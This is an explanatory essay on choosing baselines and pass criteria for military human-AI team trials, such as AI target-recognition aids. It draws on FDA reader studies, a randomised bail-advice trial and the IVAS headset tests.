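# Choosing the comparison baseline and pass criterion for human-AI team trials

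## What a human-AI team trial compares and how a pass is declared

In a human-AI team trial, people carry out a task with the help of an AI system, and evaluators score their combined result. Armed forces run such trials before issuing an AI aid to units for real use. A score means little without another to compare it with. If a crew correctly identifies 85 vehicles out of 100 with a new aid, it has improved if it would have identified 80 without the aid, but has got worse if it would have identified 90 with the equipment the aid replaced. Whoever plans the trial has to choose the comparison score and decide how the team's score must compare with it for the aid to pass.

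Late in 2025, the defence manufacturer BAE Systems was about to show an AI target recognition system on the U.S. Army's Bradley fighting vehicle, according to Breaking Defense's *BAE to debut AI-powered target recognition on Bradley, AMPVs* (2025). The company wants soldiers inside the vehicle to use the system to detect ground threats of all kinds. Don Widener, a BAE technology chief, told the outlet that when testers compared soldiers using the aid with soldiers without it, the human-machine team "always wins". The claim comes from the seller, without figures, and covers only one of the comparisons a trial could make.

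Mistakes in this kind of work can quickly affect later steps. At Ivy Sting 2, an Army exercise in Colorado in autumn 2025, the 4th Infantry Division ran recognition software on drone video. The division's commander said in the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025), a press briefing, that the software's label of "tank" generated the fire mission.

### The four arms

Testers call each condition in a trial an arm, and a full trial of the vehicle aid would have four. In the first, the aided crew works with the AI's labels on its screen, and evaluators score the crew's final answer. In the second, an unaided operator, who is the same kind of soldier, does the same task without the AI. In the third, a crew uses the legacy system, meaning the equipment and procedures now in service, which the aid would replace or join. In the fourth, the algorithm works alone, and evaluators score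 its labels without any human changes. Evaluators compare the aided crew's result with a baseline, which can be any of the other three arms.

On some vehicles the unaided operator and the legacy system are the same baseline, so they are easy to confuse. If a Bradley crew has only its sights and its training today, taking away the new aid returns it to the legacy system. The two baselines differ when a unit already has older recognition software, or a second observer whose job the aid would take over. A soldier without any of that help is an unaided operator, but no crew in the unit fights that way.

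According to *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a US National Academies study of Air Force testing, one basic sign of success is that people and AI together outperform either the unaided human, the AI alone, or an earlier version of the same combined system. The wording leaves unclear whether the system must beat all three baselines or only one, which matters because a system can easily beat one without beating the others.

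### Why the algorithm's accuracy is not the crew's accuracy

Developers can score an algorithm on stored images without soldiers present, so its accuracy is often the first figure available. In *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) argue that testing has concentrated on the performance and reliability of the technical artefact and has neglected how it works with its operators. Operators also affect the result, because they accept some of the algorithm's wrong advice and reject some of its correct advice.

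Suppose the algorithm labels 90 vehicles out of 100 correctly, and the crew without it would get 80 right. The crew sees 90 right labels and wrongly overrules nine of them, which leaves 81 correct answers. It also sees ten wrong labels, and puts four of them right. The total is 85. The aided crew has beaten the unaided operator by five points and has fallen five short of the algorithm alone. In general, if *a* is the algorithm's accuracy, *p* the share of right labels that the crew keeps and *q* the share of wrong labels that it corrects, then

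aided crew's accuracy = *a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × *q*

which here is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85. The crew improves on the algorithm only if it rescues more labels than it spoils. With a 90% accurate algorithm there are nine right labels for every wrong one, so a crew that overrules one right label in nine has to correct every single wrong label just to draw level.

Researchers have only rough figures for how soldiers respond to AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) had 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, classify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After most first answers, the cadets received advice attributed to either an algorithm or a human analyst and could revise their answer. On the easier rounds, where the image held enough information to classify the aircraft, cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time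 (95% interval 4.4% to 12.1%), compared with 18.2% for members of the public of similar age and education. The same algorithm would therefore give different results with different operators, so a trial with the wrong kind of operator may mislead even if it uses the exact software version that units will receive.

The figure for rejected right advice needs more care. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of trials (229 of 516). But the experimenters assigned right and wrong advice at random, so only about half of the 516 trials can have carried right advice, and cadets would have to have rejected nearly nine in ten pieces of it. The count more probably includes cadets whose first answer was already correct and who had nothing to change. Whatever the true figure, rejecting right advice can kill. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser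 that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, and the crew rejected its output.

According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a human-AI team will not outperform its human or its AI working alone unless the humans can understand and predict the system, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions from its output, and control it in time. A test on stored images gives no information about any of these conditions.

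### Endpoint, confidence interval and pass criterion

The endpoint is the outcome that evaluators measure to judge a trial. For the vehicle aid, the obvious endpoint is the share of vehicles that the crew identifies correctly. Evaluators could also use the time to a correct identification or the number of civilian trucks that the crew calls hostile. An aid might do well on one endpoint and badly on another.

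Choosing an endpoint also means deciding which errors count, and how much. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) had Australian trainee officers operate a simulated remote weapon. They scored a decision as correct if the trainee shot a person who produced a firearm, or held fire on a person who produced a camera or a phone. This endpoint gives shooting someone with a camera the same weight as sparing someone with a rifle. Which answers are correct can also be a matter of choice. For Ivy Sting 2, the division had spent a week training its software to recognise old vehicles on the firing range as tanks, so "tank" was the correct answer for those vehicles.

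Soldiers' opinions of a system are a very different endpoint from their accuracy with it, because a crew can like an aid that makes it less accurate. *Black Jack Soldiers, Operational Evaluation Command drive Learning at Speed* (Yano, 2026) describes how Army evaluators at a brigade exercise in California turned soldiers' views of new equipment into usability scores from 0 to 100, which let commanders compare systems quickly.

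Once they have chosen an endpoint, evaluators subtract the baseline's result from the aided crews' result. For example, if aided crews identify 85% of vehicles correctly and crews with the legacy system identify 84%, the difference is +1 percentage point. Other crews on another day would have produced a slightly different figure, so evaluators report a confidence interval, the range of true differences compatible with the trial data at a stated confidence level. At the usual level of 95%, about 95 in 100 intervals computed from many repeated trials would contain the true difference.

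Suppose the interval runs from −2 to +4, so the data are consistent with anything from a two-point loss with the aid to a four-point gain. Whether the aid passes depends on a rule called the pass criterion, which planners fix before the trial. Under a superiority test, the aid passes only if the data show that the aided crew does better than the baseline, so the whole interval must lie above zero. This interval extends down to −2, so the aid fails. Under a non-inferiority test, the data need only rule out that the aided crew is worse than the baseline by more than the margin, which is the largest loss the test will accept. With a margin of 3 points, the whole interval must lie above −3, so the aid passes. With a margin of 1 point, it must lie above −1, so the aid fails.

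A military service might accept an aid that leaves performance "no worse" if it has another benefit, such as reducing the number of people needed. Kahn and colleagues cite an account in which twenty people using the Pentagon's Maven Smart System matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than two thousand.

A smaller trial might also find +1, but with an interval from −9 to +11. The aid would then fail the superiority test and the non-inferiority test at either margin. This result would not show that the two arms are equal, because it is compatible with both a loss of nine points and a gain of eleven. Reports of "no difference" are often based on intervals like this one.

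The Australian experiments are a real instance. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed clear footage to 54 trainees and blurred footage to another 27, with correct AI labels, incorrect labels or none. The labels had no statistically significant effect in either round. The paper takes this to suggest that some of the ethical disquiet about such aids is premature, and that some of the optimism may be unfounded too. But consider the blurred round. Trainees decided correctly 69.4% of the time with correct labels and 66.7% with none, and since 27 people judged twelve clips each, at most about 108 decisions lie behind either percentage. Even on that count, and treating every decision as independent, the 95% interval for the gain from correct labels runs from roughly −10 to +15 points. A harmful aid fits inside it, and so does a very useful one. (The trainees did best of all, at 72.2%, with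 incorrect labels, which is surely noise.)

### Who tests and who decides

The US military services run operational tests through their own organisations, such as the Army's Operational Evaluation Command. The National Academies explain that developmental testing checks a design against its technical specifications, while operational testing deals with tactics and operating concepts. A team trial is mostly operational testing.

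The Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) also oversees this work. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) describes it as the department's independent authority on whether new weapons work as intended before they reach the field. Its procedures for AI-enabled systems are in *DOD Manual 5000.101* (Department of Defense, 2024). In February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 active efforts on one fast-track acquisition path, Scanlon reports. *Weapon Systems Testing* (GAO, 2026), an audit for Congress, found that staff cuts in 2025 had reduced the office's capacity. By August 2026, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026), the office had taken all its public reports off its website, which makes it harder for outsiders to learn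 what testers compared a system with.

The test report informs the decision to field an aid, but the testers do not make that decision. For most large programmes, a senior acquisition official, whom Pentagon rules call the milestone decision authority, makes it after also weighing cost, schedule and the threat. The official may field an aid that failed its trial if units need something now, or hold back one that passed if it costs too much.

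### Baseline and criterion as separate choices

Trial planners therefore have to choose both a baseline and a pass criterion, and choosing one does not determine the other. The vehicle example illustrates this. The aided crew scores 85% throughout, and for simplicity every interval extends three percentage points either side of the measured difference.

| Baseline | Baseline's score | Aided crew's difference, in points (95% interval) | Superiority test | Non-inferiority test, 3-point margin |
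|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided operator | 80% | +5 (+2 to +8) | Pass | Pass |
| Legacy system | 84% | +1 (−2 to +4) | Fail | Pass |
| Algorithm alone | 90% | −5 (−8 to −2) | Fail | Fail |

In this example, the aid would easily pass a superiority test against the unaided operator but could not pass one against the algorithm alone. With a margin of nine points, however, it would pass a non-inferiority test even against the algorithm, so a hard baseline doesn't always make the whole rule hard to pass. Anyone who waits for the data before choosing the baseline and the pass criterion can find one rule that the aid passes and another that it fails, so both have to be in the test plan before the first crew is tested.

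## The view that an aided crew must beat the unaided operator

The unaided operator has the clearest justification of the three baselines. A service that buys an aid already has the crew, the vehicle and the task, so it is paying only for the difference the aid makes. Evaluators measure that difference by comparing crews with and without the aid while keeping everything else the same. If the aided crews are no more accurate, the service cannot justify the purchase on accuracy, however well the algorithm scored on stored images.

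### What the comparison isolates

To know what the AI's label changed for one vehicle at one moment, evaluators would need the crew's results both with and without the label. They can't get both, because a crew that has seen the label can't unsee it. They therefore randomly choose which vehicles or crews get the aid and compare average scores. With enough vehicles and crews, the aid is the only systematic difference between the two groups, so any gap in scores beyond chance is its effect.

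Weaker comparisons mix the aid's effect with others. Suppose evaluators compare this summer's aided score of 85% with last winter's unaided score of 80%. The five-point gain might come from the aid, clearer air or a better-trained company, and later analysis can't reliably separate them. A comparison with the legacy system has a milder form of the same problem. If crews get new screens, procedures and training along with the AI, evaluators can't tell how much of any gain came from the AI.

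The unaided arm also shows whether the aid harms performance. An aid can distract a crew or lead it to abandon a right answer, as some of the West Point cadets did when given wrong advice. If aided crews score below unaided ones, they would do better without the aid.

Evaluators who hold conditions fixed can easily overlook the information that each crew receives. If the aid comes with a new thermal camera, the comparison measures the camera and the algorithm together. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment in which people made decisions with and without AI models. People gained more from a model when it had more useful information that their own judgments lacked. Evaluators who want to know what the algorithm adds should therefore give the unaided crew the camera too.

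### How the FDA tests aided reading

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell medical devices, has built this comparison into its rules for computer-assisted detection software, which marks places on an X-ray or scan where a doctor, called the reader, might find something abnormal. For software that looks for breast cancer on mammograms, nodules on chest X-rays and a few similar targets, US regulations require the maker to show that the device improves readers' performance when the intended users follow its instructions. A high score for the software alone is not enough. This is in effect a superiority test, usually against the unaided operator.

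FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) explains how a company should run the study, though the company may propose another method. It recommends readers working without the device as generally the most relevant comparison, because the result depends on how readers and software interact. The timing, size, shape and number of the marks may change the result, as may the reader's knowledge of the abnormalities the software can find. The same would apply to boxes drawn around vehicles on a gunner's screen.

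Much of the advice aims to keep everything except the device constant. Both arms should use the same reading method and draw on the same population of cases, if not the same images. The company should randomise readers, cases and reading conditions. If readers see the same images twice, FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that they do not answer from memory.

The order of steps in a trial should match how the aid will be used. If the software is meant as a second look, the reader interprets the image alone and then sees the software's marks, possibly in the same session. If the marks will be available throughout, the reader does the aided and unaided readings in separate sessions. Military aids differ in the same way. The West Point cadets answered before they received advice, but a gunner whose screen always shows labels may never form an independent opinion, so results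 from a trial of one arrangement may have little bearing on the other.

Companies may include more diseased or difficult cases than a clinic would see, because a study of a rare disease would otherwise need a huge number of patients. FDA warns that this will probably change how readers perform. A military trial in which half the vehicles are hostile has the same weakness if real patrols meet one hostile vehicle in fifty. Randomisation doesn't correct an unrealistic mix of vehicles, although it does make the comparison within the trial fair.

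The FDA does not always require a comparison with the unaided reader. For second-look software, the comparison can be two clinicians reading the same image, and a company can also compare its device directly with an earlier one already on the market.

### A randomised trial in court

Evaluators on a test range know what each vehicle is because they put it there. In real operations, a decision can make it impossible to find out whether it was right. If a crew destroys a truck, nobody may ever learn what the truck would have done. Judges who set bail face a similar problem. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) worked out how to compare aided and unaided judges despite this problem.

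Their data come from Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides at a first hearing whether to release an arrested person without a deposit or to require cash bail. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal record to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then turns the scores and some local considerations into a recommendation. The experimenters randomly chose the hearings in which the judge received the recommendation. Arrested people did not know whether the judge had seen it, so it could affect their later behaviour only through the judge's decision. The analysis covers 1,891 cases, which the longer preprint, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), splits into 943 without the recommendation and 948 with it.

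The judge can err by releasing someone without a deposit who then commits a crime, or by requiring cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble anyway. The researchers can see the first error in later records, but they cannot see the second, because nobody knows what that person would have done if released without a deposit.

Randomisation gets round the difficulty. Because chance sorted the cases, the share of people who would stay out of trouble if released without a deposit should be the same in both groups. The judge either releases such a person or requires cash. If advice leads the judge to release three more of them in every hundred cases, then three fewer of them in every hundred must face cash bail. Counting both kinds of error equally,

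change in errors = change in (released and rearrested) − change in (released and not rearrested)

Suppose the judge, without advice, releases 75 people in 100, of whom 15 are rearrested and 60 are not. With advice, the judge again releases 75, but 12 are rearrested and 63 are not. Wrong releases and wrong detentions each fall by three, so the judge makes six fewer wrong decisions per hundred. The researchers can calculate this change without knowing the total number of wrong decisions in either group.

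The algorithm alone is harder to evaluate, because it never decided a case. Ben-Michael and colleagues could still compute its recommendation in every hearing. Where it matched the judge's decision, the case doesn't affect the comparison, because they were right or wrong together. Where the algorithm recommended cash bail and the judge released the person, the records show which was right. They don't show this for the 89 of 943 unaided hearings in which the judge required cash bail and the algorithm would have released the person. The algorithm could have been right in all 89 or in none, so the unaided hearings alone would leave a range of about 19 percentage points for the difference in error rates. The researchers narrowed the range by combining both groups, but this design can't give a single figure. A trial in which outcomes stay hidden can therefore measure the aid's effect on human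 decisions more precisely than it can compare the human with the algorithm.

The advice changed some decisions without making them measurably better. The judge's decision matched the algorithm's recommendation in 69.9% of hearings where the judge did not see it and in 75.5% where the judge did, a rise of 5.6 points (95% interval roughly 1.7 to 9.5). Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the overall error rate or in either kind of error. They call the estimates relatively precise but present the analysis as an illustration of the method, because it covers only about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial. One possible explanation for the lack of measurable improvement is that the judge already knew much of what the score summarised. An evaluator who measured only how often the judge followed the advice would have recorded a success.

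The algorithm alone did worse than the judge in one respect, because it would have required unnecessary cash bail more often. It recommended cash in about 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25%. How much this matters depends on how bad an unnecessary cash bail is compared with a release that leads to a crime. For new crimes, the data supported preferring the unaided judge to the algorithm if the unnecessary bail was at least 1.78 times as bad. For violent crimes, the threshold in the 2024 preprint is only 0.35. The data did not support preferring the algorithm at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100. Planners of a vehicle trial need a similar ratio to weigh missed tanks against civilian trucks called hostile.

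Advice might help in some cases even if its average effect is roughly zero. Ben-Michael and colleagues searched for such cases and found that the judge should see the advice only when the risk scores were fairly high and the algorithm had flagged a risk of violence. Even this selective use would have cut the error rate by only about one percentage point.

### Soldiers with and without an aid

Military researchers have run the same comparison for more than twenty years, often with simulated aids whose accuracy they could set. These aids are now outdated, and their effect sizes are a poor guide to current recognition software. The experiments are more useful for showing how researchers held conditions fixed and how much the benefit varied.

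*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (Kogler, 2003) reports an Army Research Laboratory test of an aid meant to prevent friendly fire. Twelve military police soldiers fired live ammunition at pop-up targets, ten threats and five friends in each scenario. They shot without the aid, with a perfectly reliable aid and with one that was 60% reliable, while wearing goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light. They shot significantly fewer friendly targets with the aid (p < 0.001), and the effect varied with the darkness of the goggles. Their reaction times showed no practical increase.

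The number of threats that the soldiers failed to shoot did not change significantly, but with only twelve soldiers the experiment could easily have missed a modest increase. An increase is plausible because a soldier who hesitates over a friend may also hesitate over an enemy.

Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017), in *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, had 28 soldiers find and identify people in a virtual environment, with and without software that highlighted targets. The soldiers detected more targets with the software, especially at night. In some conditions, the researchers made the software more likely to highlight hostile people than friendly ones, or the reverse. This bias changed how readily soldiers called a highlighted person hostile, although they adjusted less than an ideal observer would have. An aid can improve detection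 while shifting the balance between two kinds of identification error, and counting only detections would not reveal the shift.

Graybeal, Gerrity and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Visual Search Cues*, controlled the task more tightly. Soldiers searched simulated infrared scenes for the one person holding a rifle. Each soldier did 150 searches, some with no cue, some with a cue exactly on the target, and some with a cue 1, 3 or 5 degrees off. The researchers also varied the range and the spacing of the crowd. Some targets take longer to find because the soldier has to turn the sensor further, so the researchers spread target positions evenly across the conditions. They used roughly equivalent positions instead of identical ones so that soldiers could not learn where to look. On a military range, this can serve the same purpose as a four-week gap for X-ray readers.

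Accurate cues helped substantially, but the benefit shrank when cues were misplaced. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, accurate cues helped most at long range, where placement errors also added the most time. This may be because the sensor's wide view covered 8 degrees, so a soldier who centred it on a cue that was 5 degrees off would not have the target in view.

In all three experiments, the gain over the unaided operator depended on conditions such as light, range or the quality of the aid. A claim that aided soldiers "always" win, like the one BAE's technology chief made about the Bradley, needs a list of the conditions tested. A service should run the comparison in the conditions it expects to fight in, including some where the aid performs badly.

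### Does anyone work unaided?

Critics can reply that where every crew already has some help, the unaided operator is an artificial opponent and beating one proves little.

Working without AI is still normal practice for some tasks, so the objection is wrong for aids to those tasks. According to Soldier Systems' *C5ISR Center Research Connects Aided Target Recognition with Small UAS* (2025), an Army release about target recognition for small drones, soldiers currently search large areas for long periods by watching the drone's video feed themselves. Any aid can also break or lose power, or an enemy can learn to fool it, and the crew then has to carry on without it.

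Comparing an aided crew with an unaided operator shows whether the aid contributes anything, even where nobody works unaided. The best time to make the comparison is before fielding. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, point out that once an organisation adopts a joint human-AI workflow, it sees only the joint result. To learn what the human would have done alone, it must pay an expert to repeat the task without the AI. Their proposed method chooses which tasks to repeat when the budget can't cover all of them. They would keep the workflow only if it also beat the AI alone, a much harder standard that none of the six clinical settings they reanalysed met.

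However, a service may know that an aid contributes something without knowing whether it contributes more than the equipment it would displace.

### A gain that hides a loss

Crews with a new aid can outperform unaided operators and still do worse than crews with the equipment it replaces. In the vehicle example, crews who scored 82% with a new aid would be two points above unaided operators but two points below crews with the legacy system. A trial that compared them only with unaided operators would show only the gain.

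Defenders of the unaided baseline can answer that such a trial takes away too much. If the unaided crew keeps everything it has today and lacks only the new aid, its score already includes the benefit of the old equipment. This works when the aid is added to what the crew already has, because the comparison then changes only one thing and a loss against current practice would show up in the trial.

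When a new aid replaces a legacy system, beating the unaided operator is not enough on its own to justify fielding it, because the crew will no longer have the old equipment. If crews perform worse with the new aid than they did with the legacy system, a trial with and without the new aid can't reveal that loss unless it also includes crews using the legacy system.

### When unaided skill declines

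The unaided baseline can also move. Soldiers who rely on an aid get less practice at recognising vehicles themselves, and if their skill fades, the score that the aid has to beat falls with it. Suppose evaluators test crews who have always trained without the aid, and similar crews who have relied on it for a year, and test both with the aid on and with it off:

| Crews | Score with the aid | Score without the aid | Gain on the day |
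|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the aid | 85% | 80% | +5 |
| Relied on the aid for a year | 83% | 74% | +9 |

In these invented figures, the aid looks almost twice as valuable after a year, although the crews who relied on it do worse both with and without it. The next product would also face an easier test. If crews scored 79% with it, they would beat the new unaided score by five points, even though soldiers scored 80% before they had any aid.

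The relevant comparison for the buyer is between diagonally opposite cells of the table: crews who have the aid and score 83% with it, and crews who never had it and score 80% without it. The lasting gain is three points, and only while the aid works. When the aid fails, the dependent crews score six points less than if they had never had it. On these figures, fielding the aid improves average accuracy only if it works for more than two-thirds of identifications.

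This problem does not refute the causal argument, since the aid causes the loss of skill, but it does mean that a one-day trial measures only part of the aid's effect. A trial that switches the aid on and off for the same operator relies on a similar assumption. Ben-Michael and colleagues had to assume that advice in one case did not affect the judge's decisions in later cases, and they used only first arrests to make this more plausible. An operator who has come to depend on the aid would break that assumption, because their unaided trials would no longer show what an independent operator can do.

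Evaluators could assign some units to train with the aid and others without it for several months, then test both groups with and without it. This would fill in all four scores in the table, but commanders may be unwilling to keep a promising aid from half their units. An easier option is to record unaided scores on a fixed set of scenes before fielding the aid, then test crews unaided on equivalent scenes every year. This would show whether the baseline was falling, although new recruits or changes in training could also cause a fall.

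None of the military experiments described here tracked unaided skill over time. The soldiers in the study by Graybeal and colleagues had at most a minute for each of their 150 searches, so they searched for no more than two and a half hours, and they had a cue to rely on for only part of that time.

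## The view that an aided crew must beat the system it replaces

If an army turns down a new aid, its crews usually keep the sights, software and procedures they already have. On this view, that legacy system is therefore the right baseline. In the vehicle example, the aid gains five points over the unaided operator but only one point over the legacy system. The five-point gain is irrelevant to the buyer because its crews would not have worked unaided.

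The comparison also reveals drawbacks that a narrower test misses. New equipment may weigh more, drain more batteries or take more of a soldier's attention. A crew that gives up its old system also loses everything that system did well, including functions that nobody thought to list when ordering the new one. If one unit uses the new system and another uses the old one on the same missions, these drawbacks affect the results even if nobody predicted them.

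Scoring whole missions matters because an accurate label helps only if the rest of the unit can act on it. If an aid lets a gunner identify a tank two seconds sooner, but the report still takes ten minutes to reach the artillery, the mission may go no better than before.

Because everything in the package changes at once, evaluators learn less about what the algorithm contributed. But the service has to decide whether to issue the whole package, and comparing it with the legacy system directly informs that decision.

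### The 2007 rule

The United States once required this comparison in its defense testing policy. Congress had told the Pentagon to review that policy, and in December 2007 the department's acquisition chief and the director of its test office (DOT&E) issued a new one. According to DOT&E's annual report for fiscal year 2008, the new policy required evaluations to include a comparison with "current mission capabilities" so that evaluators could determine "measurable improvements". The Pentagon then included the rule in DoD Instruction 5000.02, signed in December 2008.

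The rule required evaluators to use existing data, which is less demanding than running a trial with two units. The data could be records of the old system from an earlier exercise, in different weather and against a different enemy. Using them has the same weakness as comparing this summer's aided score with last winter's unaided one. If even this comparison cost too much for the benefit, the programme manager had to propose an alternative. The programme manager was also responsible for delivering the system, and so could start the process of avoiding a comparison that might make it look bad.

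The Pentagon's 2007 policy also had no pass criterion. It required evaluators to look for measurable improvements, but it did not set a minimum improvement or make fielding depend on finding one. A requirement to beat the legacy system is therefore stricter than the 2007 policy.

### What testers should hold equal

DOT&E's *Baseline Evaluation*, a short guidance document that cites the 2007 policy, recommends comparing how well a unit accomplishes its mission with the new system and with the legacy system. Testers should try to keep the mission, the terrain or environment, and the time to finish the same in both trials. They should also try to match the size, organisation and capability of the enemy and friendly forces across trials. DOT&E concedes that testers cannot control many variables, especially in force-on-force exercises, where soldiers fight a mock battle against other soldiers.

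Equal capability in the friendly force implies crews of similar skill. Using crews of equal size can be a problem when an aid is meant to reduce the number of people needed. If five soldiers with the aid can do the work of ten without it, a trial with ten soldiers in each arm will hide the main benefit. A service should test such an aid with the number of people it intends to assign.

The guidance lists several past tests as good practice, and they differ in what they can prove. The simplest is the initial operational test of the Stryker, a wheeled armoured vehicle, in which the Army tested a unit with Strykers alongside a unit with the legacy system. This design comes closest to the buyer's actual choice. With only one unit in each arm, however, better results with the Stryker could be due to a better commander rather than the vehicle.

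In the test of the M2A3 Bradley, a unit with the new version conducted operations against a unit with the older M2A1. If the two units fought each other, the test could produce a clear winner, but each unit would have faced a different enemy, contrary to the guidance's advice. Neither would have faced the foreign force it would fight in a war. A vehicle that defeats its predecessor may have a much smaller advantage against an enemy that relies on mines and drones.

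The Apache Block III helicopter produced the most clear-cut result. A team flying the older Block 2 could not complete a mission in high, hot and windy conditions, but one flying the Block III completed it "with power to spare". DOT&E says this decisively demonstrated the new helicopter's improved flight performance. One mission could be convincing because luck has little influence on whether an aircraft has enough power. Recognition aids rarely give such clear results, since crews with either system will identify some vehicles and miss others. The Apache result also comes from conditions in which extra power matters most, so it does not measure the gain on an average mission.

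The Navy needed to assess a replacement guidance and control section for a heavyweight torpedo that would fit the same space and do the same job as the old one. Testers connected real torpedo hardware to a simulation and ran the old and new versions through identical scenarios, which gave them a large sample with almost none of the variation that complicates field exercises. They then ran a limited number of trials in the water to check the simulation.

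Evaluators of a vehicle recognition aid could do something similar by recording sensor footage once and showing it to crews with the old system and crews with the new one. The method would work less well than it did for the torpedo, because crews remember scenes and get tired, and recorded footage can't change when a gunner decides to move for a better view.

### A fixed requirement instead of a comparison

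The main alternative to a legacy baseline is a score that the service sets in advance. It might pass any aid whose crews correctly identify at least 90% of vehicles. The trial then needs no second unit. The manufacturer knows what to build, and the service can write the figure into the contract.

A fixed threshold also makes sense when the threat determines what is good enough. If a crew has eight seconds to react to an incoming missile, a warning that takes nine seconds is useless, but it would still beat a legacy system that took twelve.

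But a fixed requirement is useful only if the reasoning behind the number is sound. The Defense Science Board's *Developmental Test & Evaluation* (2008), a study by the Pentagon's outside advisers, found that programme offices sometimes misinterpreted what users needed and carried the mistake into the design specification. Turning operational needs into test measures usually involved some military judgement but no well-structured method. A system could therefore meet its technical specification and still be ineffective in operational conditions.

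J. Michael Gilmore, then director of DOT&E, addressed this problem in a January 2010 memorandum, *Reporting of Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E) Results*, to the heads of the services' test organisations. He distinguished measures of performance, which describe the system itself, from measures of effectiveness, which describe the military effect of using it. An algorithm's accuracy on stored images is a measure of performance, and a unit's success in completing its mission with the algorithm is a measure of effectiveness. The crew's identification accuracy falls between the two because it includes the operators but not the mission's outcome.

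Gilmore ruled out judging operational effectiveness solely on a system's own performance parameters. Gilmore warned that a system can meet its parameters and still be ineffective when a typical unit uses it in combat with all the unit's other equipment. A system can also miss some parameters and still measurably improve mission accomplishment, in which case evaluators would be wrong to call it ineffective.

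Two invented versions of the vehicle aid show how each error could arise:

| Required accuracy | Crews with legacy system | Crews with new aid | Result against the requirement | Change from the legacy system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84% | 88% | Fail | +4 points |
| 80% | 84% | 82% | Pass | −2 points |

A service that relied on the requirement would reject an improvement in the first row and accept a system worse than its current one in the second. Testers can detect either mistake only from the legacy score. Gilmore did not order them to run a legacy arm, but they need some baseline to recognise a "measurable improvement".

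Fixed requirements still had a role under the memorandum, because the milestone decision authority needs to know whether a system has met its approved thresholds before deciding on procurement. The baseline guidance likewise adds the legacy comparison to the check of required performance. But a service that required every aid to pass both tests would reject the aid in the first row and repeat the error Gilmore described. It would do better to use the legacy comparison to judge whether an aid helps, and to set an absolute minimum only where falling below it would make the aid useless or dangerous.

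### IVAS against soldiers' existing equipment

Soldiers recently did worse with the Army's new Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) than with the equipment they already had. IVAS is a Microsoft headset that adds digital information to a soldier's view and has thermal and low-light sensors. The Army wanted it to improve soldiers' mobility, awareness and marksmanship. It is an augmented-reality display and not primarily an AI aid, so the case offers evidence about the test method but little about AI.

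In June 2022, the Army held an operational demonstration of IVAS 1.0 at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. It included two 72-hour company missions with IVAS and one with the soldiers' current equipment. Soldiers also completed three live-fire ranges with each set of equipment, by day and by night. They shot individually from fixed positions on one range, manoeuvred in pairs on another, and manoeuvred as squads on the third.

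DOT&E's public report, *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, states that the infantry company was more successful in its missions with its current equipment than with IVAS 1.0. When shooting in pairs on the range, soldiers hit fewer targets and engaged them more slowly with IVAS. They preferred their existing night-vision devices and the Nett Warrior system. Most reported at least one physical symptom, such as dizziness, nausea or eyestrain, and soldiers also complained that they could not tell friend from foe.

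The public report gives no hit rates or mission scores, so readers can't judge the size of the loss. Three missions are also too few to show how much results vary when the equipment stays the same. Using one company for both kinds of mission would remove differences between units, but practice or fatigue could then affect the results for whichever equipment came later. The shooting results make the overall finding more convincing because they agree with the mission results.

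Checking the system only against its requirements would have given a more favourable impression a few months earlier. In March 2022, a previous version met its requirement for the average time between failures that force a soldier to stop using the system. DOT&E noted that this version's display improvements varied from headset to headset and did not make soldiers more satisfied with the sensors or with their own ability to detect and recognise the enemy. The reliability requirement did not measure whether soldiers would fight better, and reliability was lower again in the June demonstration.

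The DoD Office of Inspector General found in 2022 that the Army's headset programme treated soldiers' acceptance as a measure of effectiveness without clearly specifying what level would be enough. Comparing the headset with the legacy equipment still gave evaluators a usable standard, because soldiers could say which they preferred.

Comparing whole systems can also hide useful parts. After a 2019 test of an early version of the headset, DOT&E reported that Special Forces soldiers and Army Rangers liked the features that identified persons of interest and translated text, but did not consider most of its capabilities better than their current thermal, low-light and GPS equipment. An army with such results might reject the headset but try the identification and translation software on equipment its soldiers already carry.

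The comparison came late, after a senior Pentagon official had authorised the purchase of up to 10,000 systems in December 2020. DOT&E's earlier report on IVAS describes events comparing it with current equipment in April 2021. Even after the 2022 demonstration, the Army intended to field 5,000 IVAS 1.0 headsets with better reliability and 5,000 of version 1.1, which would have a better low-light sensor.

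The Army eventually abandoned that plan. In 2026, GAO reported that nearly 10,000 headsets did not meet soldiers' needs and would go into storage, though some might be used for testing. Army Times' *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* (2026) quotes a GAO passage about an Army evaluation in which the headsets were difficult to wear and "did not perform better than existing equipment". This finding is milder than DOT&E's, since the headsets might still have performed as well as the existing equipment.

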